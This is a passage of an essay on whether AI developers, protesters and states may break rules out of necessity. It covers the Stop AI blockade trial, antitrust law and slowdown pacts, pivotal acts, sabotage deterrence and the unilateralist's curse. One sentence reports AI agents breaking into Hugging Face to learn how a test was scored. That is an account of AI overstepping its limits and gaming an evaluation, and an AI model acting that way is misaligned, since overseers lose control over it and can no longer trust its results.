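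Russell was speaking about the industry in general. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that he was not there to review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its safety policies. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. We can therefore learn much more from the evidence about what the founders feared than about whether founding OpenAI made anyone safer.

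Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company "in the exact space". Musk could reply that xAI is a counterweight to OpenAI, just as OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google. That reply is consistent, but anyone who distrusts the newest company could use the same argument to start another.

A founder's ambition doesn't show that his argument was wrong, because people often do useful things for selfish reasons. But under Robinson's proposal, it matters what founders expected. The 2015 emails are fairly favourable to OpenAI. They show people who knew the technology was dangerous and planned precautions, and nothing in them suggests a scheme to use the race as an excuse. Later founders had less reason to be surprised. By 2021 Anthropic's founders had seen from inside OpenAI how competition affects a careful company, and by 2023 Musk had seen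 what happened to OpenAI, which he had helped to create as a counterweight.

### Entrants that are small or late

A founder might answer that the race was already under way and that one more company hardly changed it. Musk once thought this about OpenAI. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he wrote that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even Tesla had a small but nonzero chance of being a counterweight.

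This reply is sometimes reasonable. A ten-person start-up that trains small models probably doesn't make Google hurry, and the legal tests make some allowance for small contributions, since California bars the defence only when the contribution to the emergency was substantial. But a company too small to speed up the race is usually too small to make it much safer, so its founders can't fairly claim a large benefit while dismissing its harms as insignificant. In the earlier example, a company with a 1 per cent chance of being first would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and bringing powerful AI forward by more than about 18 days would cancel that benefit.

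Glover's essay contains a well-known answer to the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one person's bowl, and everyone goes hungry. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed no one, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even when that fraction is imperceptible. By the same reasoning, twenty companies that each bring powerful AI forward by two weeks together take away about nine months of preparation.

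A developer's size can also change quickly. OpenAI looked weak beside Google when Musk wrote his email. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red" and begun rushing to release their own chatbot. Anthropic's record from the same period is more favourable to the idea of joining the race to make it safer. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It did not release Claude to the public until the following March, after ChatGPT had shown the world what such a system could do. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, so whatever its effect on the race was in 2022, it can no longer use small size as a defence.

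Better evidence about *t* would settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could look for several things:

- whether rivals brought forward launches or shortened tests because of a particular company's releases;
- how soon other laboratories independently made the same technical advances;
- how much of the company's funding would otherwise have gone to other AI developers, and how much was new money for AI;
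- where its researchers would have worked if it had not existed;
- which of its safety practices rivals adopted, and whether they did so because of its example.

The first item is probably the most informative, because it would capture the response that founders tend to leave out. Public release dates are only weak evidence of that response, since a company may have planned an early launch anyway. The companies' own messages about why they changed a date would be much better evidence. Musk's lawsuit made public what OpenAI's founders were thinking in 2015, and a court could obtain similar records about a launch.

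## Breaking rules to slow or stop AI

Some opponents of AI development also break rules and plead necessity. They meet one condition much better than developers do, which is that people who plead necessity must not have created the situation they cite. A retired computer science teacher, for example, did not start the AI race. The other conditions apply to opponents just as strictly as to developers.

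### The blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI is a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025, its members locked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of the door. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, had said beforehand that they had "the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" against an imminent threat to their lives, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and someone had to cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*.

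Stop AI announced that it would plead necessity over three blockades in September and October 2024, arguing that OpenAI was building "something that could kill everyone". The first member to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at the city's community college for more than 40 years. In November 2025, a member of the defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a theatre. Kaufmyn wanted him to testify in support of the necessity defence, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December. When her trial began, she still hoped to reissue it if the court allowed the defence, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

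Stuart Russell, who also testified for Musk in his case against OpenAI, was an expert witness for Kaufmyn. By June 2026 the jury had convicted her on all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the first charge because of free speech issues. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She also had to pay fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August.

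It is unclear whether the jury considered necessity. A California judge instructs jurors on that defence only if the defendant has offered enough evidence for it, and neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the verdict mentions such an instruction. An Israeli news report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), describes the jury as unpersuaded that the danger justified breaking the law. The jury may have received the instruction, but this could also be a loose description of any guilty verdict. Russell's appearance doesn't settle the question either, because a judge can admit expert evidence for another purpose, such as showing what a defendant intended, and still refuse the defence.

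If the jurors received the instruction, they decided that Kaufmyn had failed to prove at least one of its six parts, though not necessarily the one about the danger. If they didn't, the verdict shows little beyond what she had already admitted doing. An acquittal would not have made the next blockade lawful, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent.

### California's conditions applied to the blockade

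Kaufmyn could meet three of the conditions fairly easily. She had not contributed to the emergency. She also seems to have believed her claim that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and she was willing to go to jail over it. A blocked door is a small harm compared with extinction. A prosecutor could object that chaining a door might trap people in a fire, but OpenAI's offices were closed that day.

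The emergency is harder to establish. In the Hsiung case, California's appeal judges required an emergency to be unforeseen, and Stop AI had been blocking OpenAI's entrances since the previous September. Kaufmyn's best answer is his comparison with a man who has swallowed poison, whose emergency depends on how long he has left to act. Reichstadter argued that the AI companies were pushing humanity towards a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is". If so, waiting for proof that the danger is near could be fatal. But if no one knows how close it is, no one can show that it was close on 22 February 2025, and a danger one to three years away leaves time to try some lawful remedies.

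One lawful alternative was to protest on the sidewalk. The defence could answer that nobody pays attention to sidewalk protests. On the morning Kaufmyn's trial began, Stop AI emailed a press release about an event on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend. Reichstadter said that the blockades, by contrast, had "gotten attention around the world". Suing was not an obvious alternative either. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster.

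Even so, a lawful method isn't inadequate just because it hasn't worked yet. The protesters at the missile plant in *Weller* lost on this point. After the trial, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning to legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". City officials have little power over a national industry, but the group could have started campaigning at City Hall, or in Sacramento or Washington, before it bought the chain.

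The last condition is that a reasonable person would have believed the act necessary. Such a person could certainly have believed in the danger. Stop AI's members cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20 per cent, and Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". But they would find it much harder to believe that locking the door of an empty office would help prevent this. The blockade didn't stop OpenAI's computers, which were in data centres elsewhere, or affect its competitors.

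On Kaufmyn's assumptions, a real delay would have been very valuable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and someone could postpone it by one day. Each of eight billion people would then have a one in five chance of living a day longer, which adds up to about 4.4 million years of life. Almost anyone would accept a trespass for that, but the calculation assumes a delay, and nobody has shown that the blockade caused one.

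Kaufmyn wanted to "sound the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). An alarm can avert a harm indirectly if it persuades voters and they persuade lawmakers, but federal courts have refused to count this indirect effect towards a necessity defence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected the defence from people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It held that the defence is never available to protesters who break one law to object to a different law or policy. The judges reasoned that such a protest can't end the harm by itself, and that Congress can always change the policy. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, and "always" seems too strong, because a right to lobby helps little if lawmakers won't act in time. But the judges' first point accurately describes the blockade's main weakness,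 which is that it couldn't end the harm by itself.

Kaufmyn might have done better with the narrower argument that she honestly believed she was acting lawfully. Such a belief can be a defence to the kind of trespass on which Hsiung won his appeal, and one of her convictions was for the same kind. Reichstadter's speech at the door suggests that at least some of the group thought they were within their rights. But Hsiung had written opinions from lawyers. A defendant who says she is ready to go to jail will also find it harder to convince a jury that she thought she was acting legally.

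### Civil disobedience

The blockade fits the idea of civil disobedience better than that of necessity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Civil disobedience works by persuasion, so the protesters didn't need to stop any research that Saturday. Rawls thought it could be justified against a serious and clear injustice when ordinary appeals to the majority had failed. Kaufmyn would still have to show that those appeals had failed, but not that chaining a door would save anyone.

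Holdo (2026) reports in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that some people thought Kaufmyn had done what every citizen should do. He quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, who found the trial farcical because Kaufmyn went to jail while executives who say their products might cause human extinction did not. That contrast is mostly a reason to regulate the executives. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

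Other protesters have had different reasons. Khan (2026) reports in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that more than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and that police arrested 13 of them. The students objected to AI's effects on jobs, water and politics. Those are reasons to want new policies, and a protester can defend a sit-in over them as civil disobedience without claiming an emergency.

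Most people who work on AI safety have been more cautious. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) explains that they have traditionally tried to influence companies and governments from the inside, partly because they worried about being taken seriously. Their protests have since grown. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). But Tadepalli, in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), complained that the protest had been "*way too friendly*" to the company. One speaker declared "shut it down!" to cheers, then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant only self-improving AI.

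Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. Callender's demands included that Anthropic stop developing AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). In December, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures.

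Such a gap doesn't show that these advocates are insincere. Someone can be convinced of the danger (premise 1 of the numbered argument) and doubt that breaking the law would reduce it (premise 2). One commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a forum discussion of an earlier strike, argued that the strike could not force Anthropic to do anything and that probably only people who already agreed would notice it. Reichstadter did end his own 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic without an answer from Dario Amodei. But the commenter was too pessimistic about publicity, since reporters well outside the movement have covered these strikes. A hunger strike also breaks no rule and mainly endangers the striker, so protesters can do something drastic without an argument from necessity.

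### Laboratories that want to slow down together

Antitrust law may also hinder developers who want to slow the race. In the United States, it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two companies agree to delay their next models by a year, their customers have to wait. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage laboratories from cooperating on safety even where the law would allow it. The table lists several kinds of cooperation he discusses and a competition problem each might raise.

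| What the laboratories would do | How it could help | Possible competition problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test one another's models | They find dangers that a laboratory missed in its own model | They learn about a competitor's unreleased products |
| Report accidents and near misses to one another | Others avoid the same mistake | The reports contain commercial secrets |
| Adopt common technical standards | The least careful laboratory has to improve | The standards keep newcomers out |
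| Pause when a model crosses a danger threshold | Everyone has time to investigate | The agreement limits what they produce |

The joint pause carries the most legal risk. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without asking about their reasons, and safety has not been an exception. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A laboratory that pleaded necessity for an illegal pause would therefore face the same difficulty as the Oakland cannabis cooperative.

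The issue became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Subscribers filed the lawsuit on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

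Asking for a waiver is only lobbying, but the companies would need an argument from necessity if they agreed on a pause that the law forbids. They would then have to show that they had no lawful way to slow down, although several exist:

- A company can slow down on its own, as OpenAI did for about 25 days in 2026.
- Competitors can lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that restrict competition.
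- Congress can require a delay. Dario Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block risky training.
- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives those who follow it a defence to antitrust claims.

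All but the first depend on the government, which may be slow or unwilling. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). A company that slows down alone may also fall behind, which is why its leaders want an agreement. These problems are a serious objection to the current law, but they would support a plea of necessity only if the danger were going to arrive before officials could act. If two laboratories discover that their next training runs might escape their control, each can stop its own run and call the government the same day, without waiting for the other to promise anything.

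Many antitrust specialists think clearer guidance would be enough. Most of those who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Anthropic had asked for such guidance in 2024. If companies avoid lawful cooperation because they are unsure of the rules, guidance is the right remedy. Some companies already cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which arranges for them to share safety information.

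Guidance from regulators would offer less protection for a joint pause. Regulators can promise not to sue, but customers still could, and judges may read the law differently, as xAI found when it relied on a regulator's letter about its turbines. Companies that want a binding agreement to build less would probably need legislation from Congress or protection under section 708.

The leading AI companies would also need to convince people who don't trust them, because a pause agreed between them could protect them from newcomers and leave customers paying more for older models. Amodei's plan would slow Anthropic as well, which counts in his favour, but a company that might profit from an agreement shouldn't be the only judge of whether the agreement is necessary.

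### Pivotal acts and threats of sabotage

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the first group to have a powerful AI it can control must use it for a "pivotal act", meaning something that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that nobody can control. He expected such an AGI to kill everyone, and he thought that if one careful group held back, a less careful one would build it soon afterwards.

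This is an argument from necessity with human survival at stake. It is also an argument for racing, since a group can perform a pivotal act only if it is the first to build a powerful enough AI. The group would also have to be right that it can control that AI. If Yudkowsky is correct that almost nobody knows how to control such a system, a group that thinks it has succeeded is probably mistaken, and it would be giving an enormous task to an AI that might kill everyone.

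Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. If a laboratory intends to shut down its competitors by force, both the competitors and governments have good reason to fear it. They may hurry, hide their work or refuse to cooperate years before the laboratory could act. Critch preferred to reach the same result through many institutions. A laboratory with strong evidence of danger could, for example, show it to governments and let them make and enforce the rules.

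A supporter of pivotal acts could reply that governments have often failed to control dangerous research, even after accidents. That may be right, but a group able to overpower every other developer would also have unusually persuasive evidence to show a government, so it would find it hard to claim that it had no lawful alternative. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky himself called for an international ban that governments would enforce, by military means if necessary. That proposal is alarming too, but under it states would agree on a rule before anyone enforced it.

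States might also act without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, because letting it succeed would be too dangerous for them. Each state knows this, so ideally none tries. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a rival might attack an American project rests on similar reasoning, but *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat as a possible source of stability.

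Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it would almost certainly notice. A state that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to act beforehand, using incomplete intelligence about research that looks much like ordinary commercial work. It might start a war over a harmless system if it acted too early, or be too late if it waited for certainty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, so they are safer telling one another in advance what would provoke it.

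The necessity rule for states would do little to excuse a state that sabotaged a rival's AI project. A state that is racing to build superintelligence has contributed to the danger, so Article 25 would normally prevent it from pleading necessity. Under Article 26, necessity can never excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. A state that used armed force would have to rely on self-defence instead, and few governments would accept that a rival's training run is an armed attack.

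### The same premises on both sides

Racers and obstructors may both think that AI will soon be powerful enough to determine humanity's future, that the wrong outcome would be catastrophic and perhaps permanent, and that ordinary politics is too slow. From these beliefs, racers conclude that a developer may break rules to go faster, while obstructors conclude that other people may break rules to slow the developer down.

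In the earlier example of two countries racing, each faced an expected harm of 100 units, with loss of control counted as three times as bad as defeat. Suppose someone could slow a leading company, which would cut the risk of losing control from 20 to 19 per cent but lower its country's chance of winning, if control is kept, from 50 to 48 per cent. That country's expected harm would fall to about 99.1 units. If loss of control were only as bad as defeat, slowing the company would raise the expected harm from 60 units to about 61.1.

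Whether slowing the company helps or harms can therefore depend on a single disputed number. Both sides can truthfully say that the stakes are enormous, so the size of the stakes doesn't show which side is right.

A developer who runs a power plant without a permit and a protester who blocks its gate can't both be justified. If the developer is justified, the protester shouldn't block the gate, and if she is justified, the guards should leave her there. Both could have an excuse, though, and a jury might acquit them both under the Model Penal Code, which relies on what defendants believed about the facts. Acquitting both would be a reasonable way to treat two honest people who disagreed, but it would give neither of them guidance about what to do next time.

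Kaufmyn's case differs from a frontier developer's in ways that matter. Her blockade was public and did little damage, and she had no money at stake. A developer has lawyers, lobbyists and meetings with officials, so it usually has more lawful alternatives than a retired teacher like her, but its rule-breaking is more likely to achieve something than hers. Sabotage is much harder to defend than a sit-in because it can injure people and provoke retaliation, and there is often no better evidence that it would work than that a sit-in would.

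A developer could use these conditions to object that a saboteur's attack probably wouldn't stop AI, that the saboteur had not tried lawful means, and that nobody knew whether the danger was close. These are good objections, but they apply equally to a developer that breaks rules to win the race. If the size of the danger were enough to excuse the developer from answering them, it would excuse the saboteur too.

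## Who may decide that a rule gives way

A developer and a saboteur may each believe they have met every condition of necessity, and one of them may be right. Who decides still matters, because a person who breaks a rule on his own judgement makes other people bear the risk that he is wrong.

### An excuse afterwards and a permission in advance

In the 1990s, interrogators from Israel's General Security Service used physical force on terrorism suspects. They shook suspects violently by the upper body, or tied them for hours to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. One man died after interrogators shook him. A committee of ministers had approved written directives on when interrogators could use force and which officers had to agree. The government defended this with the case of a ticking bomb. It argued that if a suspect knows where the bomb is and nothing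 else will make him talk, hurting him is the lesser evil and therefore lawful. On this argument, the interrogators' superiors may explain in advance when the law allows force.

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), nine judges of Israel's Supreme Court rejected this argument. Aharon Barak, the court's president, was prepared to assume that an interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb could plead necessity if prosecuted. The plea might even cover a bomb that would explode in a few weeks, if the explosion was certain and nothing else would prevent it. But Barak described necessity as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". Courts use the defence to decide what to do with someone who has already acted. It gives officials no power to act, so ministers could not base directives on it. Only parliament could authorise interrogators to use force, by passing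 a law that respected constitutional rights.

Barak drew on legal scholars who had explained why an emergency act and a policy need different kinds of judgement. A person in an emergency considers the immediate consequences of one act, while someone writing a policy must also consider how often interrogators will pick the wrong suspect and how the practice will affect the service over the years. If a situation keeps coming up, lawmakers have time to set the rules for it beforehand.

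One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, agreed that the directives were illegal but did not want the state to be helpless in the meantime. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which interrogators could use exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases if the attorney general explicitly authorised them. None of the other judges supported this proposal.

The distinction between an excuse and a permission was hard to maintain. Barak had said that the attorney general could issue guidelines on when not to prosecute interrogators. The attorney general did so within two months, and the security service then wrote its own guidelines on how interrogators should consult their superiors. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), three judges of Israel's Supreme Court upheld both documents. Firas Tbeish, a Hamas member, said that interrogators had beaten him and held him in painful positions in 2012. An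 official inquiry found no support for most of his account, and the judges accepted its findings. But the interrogators admitted using "special means", which the government described to the judges without Tbeish's side present. The judges held that necessity covered these methods, although nobody had known when the attack they were meant to prevent would happen.

The judges thought that consulting superiors would restrain interrogators. This is plausible, because senior officers have more experience and often more information. But an interrogator with an approval procedure, and a statement from prosecutors about when they won't act against him, has most of what a permission would give him. Another of the judges, David Mintz, conceded that this objection "has its attraction". In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture criticised Israel for still exempting officials through the necessity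 defence and for allowing undisclosed special means, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Concluding Observations on Albania, Argentina, Bahrain and Israel* (2025) records that the committee was also concerned about reports of "organised and widespread torture" as a de facto state policy, which had worsened since October 2023. Those reports cover much more than the consultation procedure and don't show that it caused the abuses.

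### Companies that plan around necessity

Barak was writing about the state, but his distinction also applies to companies. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a data centre that runs a hospital's records, and an engineer starts a generator that has no permit. That is an emergency act. If the company then buys ten more generators, names a manager to approve each use and sets aside money for the fines, it has a policy. The later power cuts might all be real emergencies, but the company knew they were coming and could have applied for a permit or asked the government for an energy emergency order.

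A company can still prepare for emergencies by deciding whom to alert, what evidence to collect and which official to call. It can also write exceptions into its own promises, as developers have done with clauses about competitors. But no internal procedure can exempt it from a statute or let it override other people's rights.

Carefully drafting a procedure for breaking rules may make matters worse. Once a company has written down when it will break a rule, its staff may look for those circumstances instead of a lawful alternative. But without a procedure, a frightened employee may make the decision alone. A sensible compromise is to specify who must be consulted and what must be recorded, and to treat each breach as something the company will have to defend in public.

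### The unilateralist's curse

Honest people who want only the common good can still break rules too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that *N* people can each take some drastic step, and that taking it would in fact be a mistake. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it necessary, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one acts is

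1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a rule should give way, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. When each can act alone, the most optimistic of the five decides for everyone. A majority vote that all of them obeyed would make the mistake much less likely, because at least three people would have to make it.

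| Number of people able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts | Chance that a majority wrongly votes to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

One of the paper's examples is the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He suspected that other scientists had noticed too, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. But any physicist who had kept the same secret could have revealed it, and so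 made the decision for all of them.

The formula assumes independent errors, but AI developers' errors probably overlap, since they hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same forecasts. If all five relied on the same report, they would all be right or all wrong, and the chance that somebody acted would stay at 10 per cent. A vote wouldn't help, because they would all vote the same way. A rival's surprise launch might also raise *p* for everyone at once.

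Critics have objected that the unilateralist's curse may be a good thing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. They suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak. Ellsberg also differs from a developer that releases a dangerous model, because he gave the public information to make its own decision, while the developer decides for the public.

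*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the problem doesn't affect everyone who could act alone, since a rational person who knows about it will be more cautious. The original paper calculates how much more. In its example, both the true value of an act and people's errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever she estimates the value at more than 0. If two people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. This advice is useful but hard to apply in an emergency, when a person can rarely count the others in her position, let alone calculate a threshold.

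### Distrusting one's own exceptions

A single judge also has reason for doubt if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a company's executives are tempted to break a safety rule 1,000 times, and breaking it is really necessary in ten of those cases. The executives judge well. They recognise 90 per cent of the real emergencies and mistake only 10 per cent of the other cases for emergencies. They will therefore identify nine real emergencies and 99 false ones. When they conclude that they must break the rule, they will be right about 8 per cent of the time.

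Those executives are impartial, but Yudkowsky argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people usually aren't. In his account, human beings evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. A person's sense that seizing power would help everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would. He called this running on "corrupted hardware" and proposed the seemingly contradictory rule that people should refuse, for the group's sake, to seize power by cheating, even when the group would gain from it.

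Yudkowsky did not think such rules were absolute. He accepted that killing one innocent person to save five could be right for a being that could really know the killing would save them. He thought that a society of AIs with accurate estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power would not need the rule. That exemption is for an imagined kind of AI, and the actions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI scored a test give little reason to think real AIs are close to qualifying.

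The evolutionary story is speculative, and self-interest can also favour obeying the rules, as when an employee keeps her job by keeping quiet about a dangerous model. Yudkowsky's argument is best understood as a warning about conclusions that benefit the person who reaches them. It therefore counts more heavily against a developer that concludes it must race than against an employee who concludes she must resign and tell a regulator.

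### Evidence on self-serving judgement

Psychologists have tested whether people judge themselves more gently than they judge others. In a small experiment in the 1990s, Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to divide a pleasant task and a dull task between themselves and a stranger. The students could flip a coin to decide, and about half did. Nine in ten of those who flipped ended up with the pleasant task, though a fair coin would have given it to about half.

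Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested people with a similar choice in 2007. Some participants gave themselves the easier task and rated how fairly they had acted. Others watched someone else do the same and rated that person's fairness. People were more lenient towards themselves and members of their own group, even when the experimenters had created the groups minutes before.

The result about groups has not replicated well. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the study online with 610 Americans and ran a version with political parties on another 606. They did not reproduce the original findings, though they found some favouritism towards people's own group in the first experiment and some harshness towards political opponents in the second. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications,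 lists the attempt as failed.

*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), a newer experiment, reports much stronger effects. It divided 150 people into three groups and measured the gap between how they judged their own act and how they judged the same act by someone else. The average gap was 0.50 in the control group, 1.01 among people whose self-control the researchers had tried to exhaust, and 0.03 among people given a distracting mental task. The last two groups differ by about three standard deviations, so almost everyone in the self-control group would show a larger gap than almost everyone in the distracted group. Effects that large are rare in psychology, and it would be unwise to rely on them until another team replicates them.

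A company also can't expect an ethics seminar to keep its executives honest about emergencies, because replications have weakened the evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less on a puzzle test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Among people who had the chance to cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled ten books from school. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined new attempts by 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. In its main analysis, the commandments group claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles than the books group.

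The experiments suggest that people sometimes favour themselves, but they don't give an amount that could be used in a formula. The participants were students and online volunteers with little at stake, and an executive with billions of dollars at stake might be more biased, or more closely watched. The case for an outside judge doesn't depend on settling this, because the 41 per cent and the 8 per cent above were both calculated on the assumption that nobody is biased.

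### Stating the exception openly

One proposed test is whether the rule-breaker could announce the exception in advance. Immanuel Kant suggested in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if publicity would defeat its principle. A start-up that plans to copy pirated books until it can afford to buy them would fail this test, because publishers would sue as soon as it announced the plan. A developer that plans to give hospitals early access to a model during a cyberattack would probably pass, because most people would welcome the plan.

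Some evidence indicates that publicity affects behaviour. In an experiment in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (2019), people who felt morally superior and cared about being moral made more moral choices in public, but were as likely as others to cheat in private. This supports using publicity as a check, but also suggests that the check works through reputation and may do little to improve anyone's judgement.

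Kant noticed a weakness in his publicity test. Someone powerful enough has no need to hide his intentions, so being able to announce a plan doesn't show that the plan is just. A developer with no serious rivals could openly declare that it will ignore safety rules whenever it likes. Secrecy is also sometimes legitimate. A company repairing a flaw in hospital software shouldn't tell criminals where the flaw is. It could still publish the general exception, such as shortening testing to stop an attack on a hospital, and give the details later.

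### A disaster clause

Another approach is to build the exception into the moral rules. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. Critics reply that this could require someone to keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent a disaster. Brad Hooker answered in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that the best set of rules would include one requiring people to prevent disasters, which would override the others when necessary. He did not extend this exception to every case where breaking a rule would do slightly more good, because people who accepted that could hardly trust one another.

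Hooker's clause is useful here because its supporters have to consider what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it. The executives in the earlier example would use it on 108 occasions, nine of them real emergencies. If a needless breach did only minor damage, the clause would be worth having, since it would prevent nine disasters. But if each needless breach of a safety rule had more than about a 9 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster, the 99 mistakes would cause more than nine disasters on average, and people would be better off without the clause.

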